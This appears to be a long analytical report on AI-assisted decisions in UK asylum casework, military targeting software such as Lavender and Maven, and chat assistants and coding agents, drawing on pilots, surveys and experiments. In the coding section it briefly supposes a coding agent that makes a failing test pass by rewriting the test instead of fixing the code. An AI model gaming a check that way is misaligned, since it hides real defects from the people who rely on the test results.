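The Home Office gives these officials two AI systems. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a large language model to condense the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document. Asylum Policy Search is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in particular countries. An official could ask it, for example, whether the police in a country protect gay men from violence. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) says that both run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) says that no published government document names the model. Officials have had the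 search since July 2025 and the summaries since 27 April 2026.

The department maintains that neither system replaces any part of the decision. Norris (2026) says in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that officials must still read all the evidence and case notes about an applicant before they decide. They must also open the full country notes rather than rely on the chat assistant alone.

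To write a summary, the software has to select what matters in the interview, which the official would otherwise do herself. It therefore performs part of her task, even though a summary looks like information because it gives no score or recommendation. The search takes over less of her work. She chooses the question, so she knows what she is looking for and has some idea whether the answer covers it. She does not know what there is to find in an interview she has not read.

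### What the pilots found

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots that ran between May and December 2024. Each pilot compared officials who used a system with officials who did not, in two units that the department chose because they were available. The summary pilot had two eight-week phases, and officials logged their own cases.

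| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials using the system | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials working without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without the system | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Users who answered the survey | 26 | 39 |
| Would go on using it | 65% | 54% |
| Confidence in the output | 23% not fully confident | 79% confident, 5% not confident |

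The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the average time to review a transcript, so that time must have fallen from about 72 minutes to 49.

Technical specialists checked every summary before officials saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. To keep the pilot technically simple, the designers had left references to the transcript out of all the summaries.

Removing the faulty summaries protected the applicants, but it limits what the pilot can show about ordinary use. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and upheld a similar share in both groups, so the department concluded that the summaries had no effect on quality. That conclusion applies only to summaries that a specialist had already approved. The evaluation does not give the sample size, and the reviewers could easily have missed a rare but serious problem. If a bad omission changed one decision in 200,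 even the full set of 334 cases would contain only one or two such decisions.

The pilot also did not measure how much officials miss when they read a long transcript themselves. A tired reader can overlook a remark on page 31 too, so the 9% does not show that summaries are worse than unaided reading.

The survey was small, and the 23% who were not fully confident amount to six people. Most users (77%) said that the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% said that it gave them the right amount of information. (Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reported this as the share who got the correct information, which would be a much more serious complaint.)

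### A threat that the summary leaves out

Suppose a man tells his interviewer that the police held him overnight after a demonstration in 2021. Most of the interview concerns that night. Later the interviewer asks why his brother moved to another city, and he says that two men came to the brothers' shop and threatened to kill them both if he kept going to political meetings. The interviewer moves on to the man's journey to Britain. The summary covers the demonstration, the night in the cell and the journey, but leaves out the threat.

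Every sentence in this summary is true, but it omits the threat, which is the best evidence that somebody is looking for the man now. The official who reads it learns only that the police held him once, years ago, and then released him, so she may reasonably conclude that he is no longer being sought. If she had known about the threat, she could have asked who the men were and whether they had come back.

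If the summary had wrongly said that the police held him for a week, she could have searched the transcript for "police" and found the mistake in a minute or two. She can't search for the threat it left out, because she doesn't know about it. She will find it only if she reads as far as the question about his brother, and she has to read the whole transcript to be sure nothing else is missing. That takes as long as it did before the department had the software, plus the time she spends on the summary.

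The omission can also hurt the applicant later. If he mentions the threat in a further statement, an official who knows his case only from the summary may think he has just made it up.

He could appeal against a refusal, but appeals are slow and expensive. The opinion for Open Rights Group cites a press report that each appeal costs about £4,000. If an hour of an official's time costs £30, the 23 minutes saved per case are worth £11.50, and one extra appeal cancels the saving on about 350 cases. The appeal judge might also start from a summary. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges may use a version of Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the evidence, although their instructions forbid using it for analysis.

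### How often language models get summaries wrong

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models described results more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three of them, including GPT-4o, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

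A model can overgeneralise by dropping a qualification. Suppose an applicant says he went back to his village once, at night, for his father's funeral. If the summary includes only his return to the village, an official might take it as a sign that he was not afraid to go there.

These percentages do not apply to asylum interviews, which are a very different kind of text. Research cited in the opinion for Open Rights Group points to two weaknesses that seem more relevant. Models can miss information in the middle of a long text, and they have difficulty with what a story implies but does not state. A summary could easily omit a threat mentioned once, halfway through the interview, in answer to a question about somebody else.

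The Home Office's own later checks are more directly relevant. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation published in October 2026, found that these checks showed a higher error rate than the pilot, and that the department's experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Illingworth reports 45 failures among 203 summaries, or 22%. If those 203 were a random sample, the true rate would probably be between 17% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%. But the department has not published its marking form or the results, so stricter marking could explain part of the difference. It is also unclear how many failures were serious, such as a missing threat, and how many were minor, such as a wrong date.

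### Whether officials still read the transcript

The barristers suspect that officials do not read everything. They argue that the summaries would save little or no time if officials checked each one against the whole transcript, so the department must expect officials to rely on the summaries to some extent.

This does not quite follow. The department says that the summaries are partly meant to help officials refamiliarise themselves with a case, and users in the pilot described them as a refresher. An official who conducted the interview or has already read the transcript may need to return to it when she writes her decision. The summary could spare her that, and she might remember the threat and notice that it was missing. Officials with summaries still took about 49 minutes on average, so they were probably doing more than reading a short document. But the 23 minutes they saved could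 have come either from not rereading a transcript or from skimming parts of one they had never read, and the pilot did not distinguish between the two.

The three tests from the start of the report therefore give different answers. The summary is a decision aid for an official who reads the transcript first, because she has already judged for herself what matters, but if she reads only the summary, the software has performed that part of the task. If the department withdrew the software, officials could probably go back to reading transcripts, as they did before April 2026. That would become harder if managers raised caseloads to use up the time saved, and Context reports that the government plans new targets to speed up parts of the process. The summary does worst on the remaining test, because its reader cannot tell what is missing unless she has read the transcript.

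This also affects who is to blame for a missed threat, which depends largely on whether the official had time to read the file. If her caseload left her no time and her managers knew it, they bear most of the responsibility, and the rule that she must read everything mainly protects the department. The Home Office could check whether officials read the transcripts by recording which pages they open. It could also test them with summaries that omit something important, as a bank can test its loan officers with wrong scores.

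### Challenges from campaigners and MPs

In 2025 the campaign group Foxglove criticised the pilot because nearly one in ten summaries was faulty. According to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, Foxglove called on the government to pause the rollout and asked for the Home Office's assessment of the software's effect on equality, which the department declined to release.

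The barristers' opinion of March 2026 concludes that the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully by not telling applicants that it uses the software. It also argues that an official who relies on a faulty summary may overlook relevant evidence or base her decision on a mistake of fact, either of which could make the decision unlawful. The opinion is advice to a campaign group, not a court ruling. The department had already said, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it would not tell applicants because officials still had to review the full transcript, a reason that holds only if officials actually do so.

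In April an MP asked how the department keeps inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching officials. Norris replied that officials must read all the evidence, that regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document, and that the department was setting up a way for them to give feedback. He did not mention any check on a summary before an official sees it. Alsherif and Deen say that officials do not have to compare the summaries with the transcripts. This is compatible with Norris's answer, since an official can read both without comparing them. Feedback is more likely to reveal false statements than omissions, because officials are less likely to notice omissions.

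The department has confirmed that it did not follow the government's AI Playbook, a set of principles for public bodies, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots ended before the Playbook came out in February 2025, so this is a fair excuse for them, but Alsherif and Deen point out that it does not cover the later rollouts.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee thinks a human in the loop is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to examine the output properly. An official with the transcript on her computer has the information, but she may not have time to use it. By late October the Home Office had not changed its position. It replied that trained specialists make the decisions and that it plans to publish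 updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a Guardian story.

### Links, indexes and a copy for the applicant

One obvious improvement is to link each sentence of the summary to the passage it came from, so that an official can check it with a click. Some of those interviewed after the pilot said they saved little time because the summaries had no references. This suggests they were already going back to the transcript and would have used links. But the department interviewed only 11 people, and what they said they wanted is weak evidence of what busy officials would do. Users of the policy search said it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries, but they did not say how often they opened the references, so this does not settle whether officials would use the links either.

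Links also do little about omissions, because each one starts from something that the summary includes. The software could use the links in reverse, shading every part of the transcript that the summary draws on. The official would then read the unshaded parts, where she would find the threat. If the summary drew on 15 of 50 pages, she would still have 35 to read, saving at most 30% of the reading. That is close to the saving in the pilot, and she would be far less likely to miss something.

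The barristers suggest an index that labels the transcript, for instance by listing the paragraphs in which the applicant describes torture. An index can leave out a paragraph too, but an official using it goes to the applicant's own words and may notice other things on the same page.

The applicant is the person most likely to notice that the threat is missing, because he remembers mentioning it. He can already correct the record of his interview, but as Illingworth points out, he never sees the summary. If he were shown it, somebody would have to translate it, and an applicant without a lawyer may not realise which omissions matter. Even so, showing it to him would provide a check that does not depend on the official having time to read the transcript.

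## Military targeting: lists of suggested targets and the officer who approves them

Armies have even more reason than asylum officials to catch mistakes before they act, because an air strike cannot be appealed the way a decision based on a faulty summary can. However, most proposed rules on AI in war cover weapons that choose their own targets but not software that suggests targets to an officer, even though that software may do most of the choosing.

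On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, a New York Times investigation found that operators had sent the drone there and that its software then picked the exact object to hit, apparently the propane tanks. The proposed rules are about weapons like this drone. Software that suggests targets might instead search phone records and video for suspected fighters and show an officer a name, and if she approves it, a pilot drops an ordinary bomb.

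### What the American directive covers

The main U.S. policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can select targets and attack them with no more input from a person. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets that its operator has chosen. For example, a missile that steers itself to the aircraft a pilot chose is semi-autonomous.

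Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are some autonomous weapons that a person supervises, such as guns that shoot down rockets aimed at a base, where waiting for the supervisor to approve each shot could get people killed. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and to limit its use of waivers.

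The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify what level is appropriate. Many people believe that it requires a human in the loop, which Horowitz (2025) calls a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. If the air force installs a program in a drone that attacks, without human confirmation, the people the program identifies, the drone needs senior approval. If the same program sends its findings to an officer, it does not need senior approval, even if the officer approves each finding within seconds. The law of war still applies to the strikes.

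The 2012 version of the directive defined target selection as determining that a target is to be engaged. By that definition, an officer who approves a name has selected the target, even if software found him, classified him as a fighter and recommended attacking him.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for faster adoption of military AI.

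### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way. It wants a treaty to ban those that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Software that recommends an attack falls outside this proposal because an operator still decides whether to fire.

There are practical reasons to treat autonomous weapons differently from software that suggests targets to an officer. An autonomous weapon can kill somewhom nobody had considered as a target. Software that analyses intelligence has many harmless uses, and inspectors could not easily tell from the program how carefully officers check its suggestions. The ICRC has addressed this software separately, arguing that it should support human judgment and not replace it.

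A draft discussed at the UN talks in Geneva in September 2026 would have required a person to check targets identified by AI before an attack. According to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, which relays a Washington Post story, the American and Russian delegations got this requirement removed on the last day, along with requirements that AI systems act predictably and reliably. The story relies on three unnamed people who knew what happened in the closed sessions. The requirement might have achieved little unless the text also defined what a check had to involve.

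In November the talks ended with an agreement to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, which may or may not be binding. The ICRC regretted the result, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier (quoted in Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks work by consensus, so any of the 128 countries in the underlying convention can block a rule.

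### Lavender

The best-known software for suggesting targets is Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. Abraham (2024) described it in *‘Lavender’*, an article for the magazine +972 based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The data reportedly included some civil defence workers, which could have led the program to give other such workers high scores.

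The officers said the army knew Lavender was right only about 90% of the time. But according to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check why the program had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man, since the militant groups' fighters were men. Another passage, quoted by Common Dreams, suggests that officers checked more at first.

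The Israeli military disputes much of this. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. It told the Guardian that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

| Question | Abraham's sources | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A program that scores people and marks suspects | A database for cross-referencing intelligence |
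| What does being listed mean? | Up to 37,000 people became potential targets | It is not a list of people the army may attack |
| How often is it wrong? | About 10% of the time | Its statement gave no figure |
| What do officers check? | Often only that the target is a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |

The military has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, and Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that it did not deny that Lavender exists. The number of people listed, the error rate and the 20-second figure come from the unnamed officers, and Fortune could not verify them. The Guardian's report of the same claims is not independent confirmation, because Abraham had shared his interviews with the newspaper.

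Both accounts of the review could be partly true. The army may have had a rule that analysts must examine every target, and officers with thousands of names to get through may not have followed it. A rule alone is weak evidence of what people do, and the same applies to the Home Office's similar rule about reading asylum interviews.

### What an officer can check in 20 seconds

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name clears 180 an hour, so ten officers could clear all 37,000 in about 21 hours. If 10% of the names are wrong, each officer sees about 18 wrong names an hour.

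In 20 seconds the officer could read a name, an age and an address and look at a photograph, but she could not listen to the man's calls or find out whether he shared a name with a militant or was using a phone that used to belong to one. Abraham's sources mentioned both kinds of misidentification.

An officer who checks only that the target is a man catches very few errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and ten of those belong to women. Removing those ten leaves 90 wrong names among 990, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%.

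A short review can be careful. Radiologists in the German screening study typically spent 16 seconds on a "normal" mammogram, but they had the whole image in front of them, whereas an officer who sees only a name and a score has almost none of the evidence. Review time also limits how much she can check. If she spends 20 seconds on evidence that takes half an hour to read, she has not reviewed it independently, though spending the full half hour would not prove that she had.

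The 20-second figure is also one source's description of usual practice, not a measured average. A commander could reasonably give final approval quickly if an analyst had already studied the evidence, but the sources make the more serious claim that nobody was required to study it.

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and, when in doubt, to treat a person as a civilian. Reviewing each of 37,000 names for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, or 37 days for 50 officers working ten hours a day. A large army at war could find 50 officers, but some targets would move during the delay, which would be a military disadvantage. Even so, it is hard to see how 20 seconds per name could be all that was feasible for most of the list.

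### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, video and other intelligence on a map, and marks possible targets for officers to approve. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that American forces had used Maven to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. One targeting officer said he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with it, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it.

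Bloomberg also reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, so an officer who looks at the image can correct many of the program's mistakes. Forty-five seconds may be enough to recognise a tank. But a photograph does not show whether a man belongs to an armed group, so the same 45 seconds would be much less useful for checking a name on a list like Lavender's.

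Armies have since begun to use language models as well. Glavcom, citing the Washington Post, reports that the American military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. One officer working without a break would have had 86 seconds for each target, while 50 teams sharing the work would have had 72 minutes, so readers can't tell from the number of targets alone how carefully anyone checked them. "Identify" could mean either finding new targets or sorting through ones that analysts had known about for years.

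American doctrine may give officers a smaller role in future. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 to envisage a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the ten-level scale, this looks like a move from approval (level 5) to veto (level 6) or beyond. The doctrine also states that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

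The Pentagon says that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If selecting a target means giving final approval, the claim can be true even when software has proposed every target on the list.

### The military case

Commanders have good reasons to want this software. Drones, satellites and phone intercepts produce far more information than analysts can read, and a threat they miss may kill soldiers or civilians. A program does not get tired or want revenge for a friend's death. An army that finds a rocket crew sooner may be able to stop the crew from firing. Commanders also know that their enemies are developing the same technology.

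Supporters also argue that better intelligence spares civilians. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 claims that AI can help the military carry out precise operations that minimise civilian harm, but it offers no evidence. The claim is plausible for some tasks, such as noticing that a building marked as a barracks has become a school.

More accurate software can still lead to more mistakes, because it also finds more targets. Suppose that analysts working alone find 100 targets a month and are wrong about 20. Software that finds 1,000 and is wrong about 100 has half the error rate but makes five times as many mistakes. If the army attacked only 100 of the software's targets, it would make about ten mistakes, half as many as before. The benefit to civilians therefore depends on whether commanders use the software to choose targets more carefully or to attack more of them.

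Israel's systems reportedly increased the number of suggested targets. According to The Conversation, a +972 report described one program, Habsora, as identifying buildings to bomb "almost automatically".

The claimed 90% accuracy also refers only to whether the person was a militant. The Conversation describes a third reported program, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when people marked by Lavender returned home, often to their families. A strike on a correctly identified fighter can still kill his children or others in the building. The law requires a separate judgment about whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and Lavender's score does not help with it.

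### Whether a fast approval differs from a machine's choice

If an officer approves every name the program suggests, the army attacks the same people as it would if the program controlled the weapon. The EU court's test for credit scores is whether a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By that test, Lavender would be making the decisions if Abraham's sources are right, and probably only supplying information if the military is right.

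An officer's approval makes some difference even when it takes only seconds. She can refuse a name that is obviously wrong, and new information can arrive before she approves. She also has to be willing to approve the killing, so she might object if the list suddenly doubled in length. These are safeguards against gross errors, but they do little to protect a man whom the program has wrongly but plausibly marked as a militant.

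Fast approval is also harder to excuse than some uses of autonomous weapons. A gun that defends a base against rockets has to fire within seconds, but an officer usually has time to read the evidence against a suspected militant, so approving targets quickly is the army's choice. Rules meant to keep human judgment in decisions to kill make little sense if they apply to the gun but not to the list of suggested targets.

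### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. A machine that changes its own rules through experience may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or controlled, so it would be unfair to blame either.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considered who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon killed soldiers who had surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make such mistakes, and the commander did not order this one. Blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can punish it. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

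The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for choosing to rely on the machine, even if she could not predict each mistake. An artillery commander cannot know which shell will go astray, but she knows that some will, and she is responsible for firing near a village anyway. Sparrow considered this reply and thought it unfair to the commander when the weapon chooses its own targets. His objection is strongest when she could not have known how often the weapon would fail. If she knows that one target in ten will be wrong, she understands the risk she is taking, and it is fair to hold her responsible for it.

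When software suggests targets, there is always someone to blame because an officer approved each name, but the blame may fall on the wrong person. An officer ordered to process 180 names an hour could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the commanders who set that pace and decided that nobody had to read the raw intelligence. If the reported error rate of about 10 percent is right and she knew it, she bears some blame for approving what were probably about 18 wrong names an hour. But her superiors also knew this and had more power to change it.

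Criminal law may still fail to punish any of them. The International Criminal Court generally requires proof that the accused acted with intent and knowledge. A commander who accepted a known risk of hitting civilians, but did not mean to hit them, may therefore avoid conviction even if she is morally to blame. The state can still owe compensation for unlawful attacks by its forces.

American policy keeps responsibility with the people who use AI. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles, which directive 3000.09 incorporates, its personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations also reads the June memorandum as placing accountability for military AI within the chain of command. But the memorandum's accountability clause concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, so it adds little about responsibility for mistaken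 strikes.

Commanders also need to know how often the software is wrong. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A commander who uses an unmonitored system may truthfully say that she did not know its error rate in combat. Her ignorance is a weaker excuse if she could have asked for monitoring, but much of the blame shifts to the officials who deployed the system without it.

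## Chat assistants and coding agents: asking for an explanation or handing over the work

Someone using a chat assistant decides with every request how much of the work to hand over, whereas an officer who receives a list of suggested targets has no say in how much the software has already done.

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more. A programmer there runs a test, a small program that checks whether the shop's software works correctly. The test places an order for exactly £50 and fails because the software charges for delivery. She asks a chat assistant why, and it replies that the code gives free delivery only above £50, while the test requires it at £50 too. The assistant has done the analysis, but she still has to decide, based on what the shop promised, whether the code or the test is wrong, and then write the correction.

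If she asks for a fix instead, the assistant gives her a corrected line to copy into the program. The assistant has then also decided that the code was wrong, though she may notice this when she pastes the line.

She could also give the whole job to a coding agent, which uses a language model to open files, change them and run tests by itself. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague usually has to approve before it becomes part of the software. The agent can make the test pass by correcting the code or by changing the test to expect a £4 charge, and in both cases she sees that all the tests pass.

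The same language model could do all of this. On the ten-level scale, suggesting a line of code is level 4, and an agent that waits for approval before acting is level 5.

### How Anthropic measures delegation

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its assistant, Claude. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sorts each conversation into one of five types. Two count as automation: directive use, such as asking for a translation, and feedback loops, such as having Claude rewrite an email and then asking for a more casual version. The other three count as augmentation: learning, validation (getting feedback on one's own work) and task iteration, in which the user and Claude develop something together.

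Asking why the test fails would probably count as augmentation, and asking for the fix as automation. A conversation in which the programmer does both still gets only one label.

On Claude's chat website, 52% of conversations in November 2025 were augmentation and 45% were automation, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*. In the previous edition, automation led by 49% to 47%. The trade site PPC Land reports that augmentation reached 53% in February 2026. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that automation was more common among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, but its share there had fallen sharply by February.

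Anthropic is describing its own product here, and Claude classifies the conversations. Augmentation's lead in November was so narrow that automation would actually have been ahead if Claude had wrongly labelled just four in every hundred conversations as augmentation. Claude also judges whether conversations succeed. Anthropic notes that people tend to bring Claude tasks they are confident will work, so its success rate is weak evidence of how it would do on other tasks.

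The labels also describe only what people ask for, not how they use the reply. A student who asks for an explanation and copies it into her essay has handed over the work, while a translator who asks for a draft and checks every line against the original still does much of the work herself.

Anthropic (2026) reported ratings of how much Claude decides by itself, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Its coding agent, Claude Code, averaged 0.37 points higher than its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people handed over more of the work on the same tasks. For example, producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a chat or office conversation but a single prompt in Claude Code. Among sessions that used the same class of model, the gap was still 0.26 points. The product may affect how much people hand over, though people may also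 choose Claude Code because they already intend to delegate.

Anthropic rates AI's role in its own research on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This is again the company's own rating, based on its internal records.

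### What people want to hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of what people would like to delegate to AI, which usage figures do not show. The respondents were 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks that an AI agent might do, in nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel, and less willing to delegate tasks involving mental health, physical health or their profession.

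People wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, wanted it to lead, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted less if they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Privacy concerns varied widely but made no clear difference to how much automation people wanted once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other factors.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that delegation involves separate choices about how much the agent carries out, how closely the person works with it, who leads and who has final authority. In their written answers, participants often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final say. For example, a traveller might let an agent compare flights, pick the best one and fill in the forms, but press "buy" herself.

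Lubars and Tan (2019) combined these choices into one scale in an older survey, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*. They asked about 100 tasks and offered four options: the person works alone, the person leads and AI assists, AI leads and the person assists, or AI works alone. Most people preferred to lead, with some help from AI, and the average response did not favour AI working alone for any task. The traveller is hard to place on this scale because the agent does nearly all the work but she makes the decision.

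Wheeler and colleagues also collected more data on each task, about 58 judgments compared with five in the older survey. But both surveys asked about imagined situations, and people may behave differently when a real agent could save them an hour. Final authority also gives the traveller little control if they press "buy" without checking the dates.

### Answers, hints and explanations

Several experiments have tested how different kinds of help affect what people can later do alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised with their textbooks and notes, and others with an ordinary chat assistant based on GPT-4. A third group used GPT Tutor,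 a version that drew on input from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave hints rather than answers. All the pupils then took an exam without help.

During practice, pupils with the ordinary assistant did 48% better than those with only textbooks and notes, and pupils with GPT Tutor did 127% better. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary assistant did 17% worse than those who had never had an assistant. GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but its users' big advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam.

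Bastani and colleagues assigned the kind of help at random, so pupils' study habits are unlikely to explain the difference. But GPT Tutor had the teachers' input as well as the hints, so the trial does not show what effect the hints had on their own.

Microsoft Research compared the effects of answers and explanations on people practising standardised mathematics problems. Some participants tried each problem and then saw only the correct answer. Others got an explanation from GPT-4, either before or after trying the problem. On a later test without help, people who had received explanations did better than those who had seen only answers, and they gained more if they had tried the problem first. Unlike the Turkish pupils, the answer-only group could not use the answer to avoid trying, so the experiment suggests that explanations help beyond what people learn from the attempt.

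In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well programmers learn on the job with and without AI. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to all of them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored about 50% and the others about 65%, according to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research. The paper calls this gap 17%, but the difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant did not make people significantly faster at the tasks.

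Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% |
| Asked only for code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
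| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% |

Programmers who asked conceptual questions did much better than those who delegated, but only access to the assistant was randomly assigned. The programmers chose how to use it, and the more curious or able ones may have chosen to ask questions. The groups were also tiny. Even if asking questions protected learning, it did not clearly lead to more learning than working alone, since the seven who asked only conceptual questions scored about the same as the programmers with no assistant.

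*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out the same weakness and describes other trials. In a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, the opposite of Shen and Tamkin's result. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, help improved immediate performance but harmed later unaided work, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. The pattern is only suggestive because these people also chose what to ask for. The Turkish and Microsoft experiments are better evidence about the effect of the kind of help because the researchers assigned it.

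People may not be good judges of what they have learned. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic found that those who delegated more were about as likely as those who delegated less to say they learned more with AI. Anthropic accepts that the skills of those who delegated more could still be eroding. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, though, programmers without the assistant reported learning more, so they had some sense of the difference.

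### Twice as many changes to review

The weaker scores on finding errors are worrying because someone has to check the code that AI writes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests merged into the software per engineer. The company reached the target in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

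| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests a person reviewed and commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of reviewers grew by half, but the company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical pull request also grew, so each reviewer may have faced roughly 2 × 61/35 = 3.5 times as many lines.

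The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If that share is applied to the total, the number that no person reviewed grew about

3.1 × 32/11 = 9 times.

The number on which people commented also rose, to about 3.1 × 21/39 = 1.7 times what it had been. So reviewers were doing more work than before, but AI had increased the amount of code much faster.

Reviewers seem to have paid less attention to all code, whether or not AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision.

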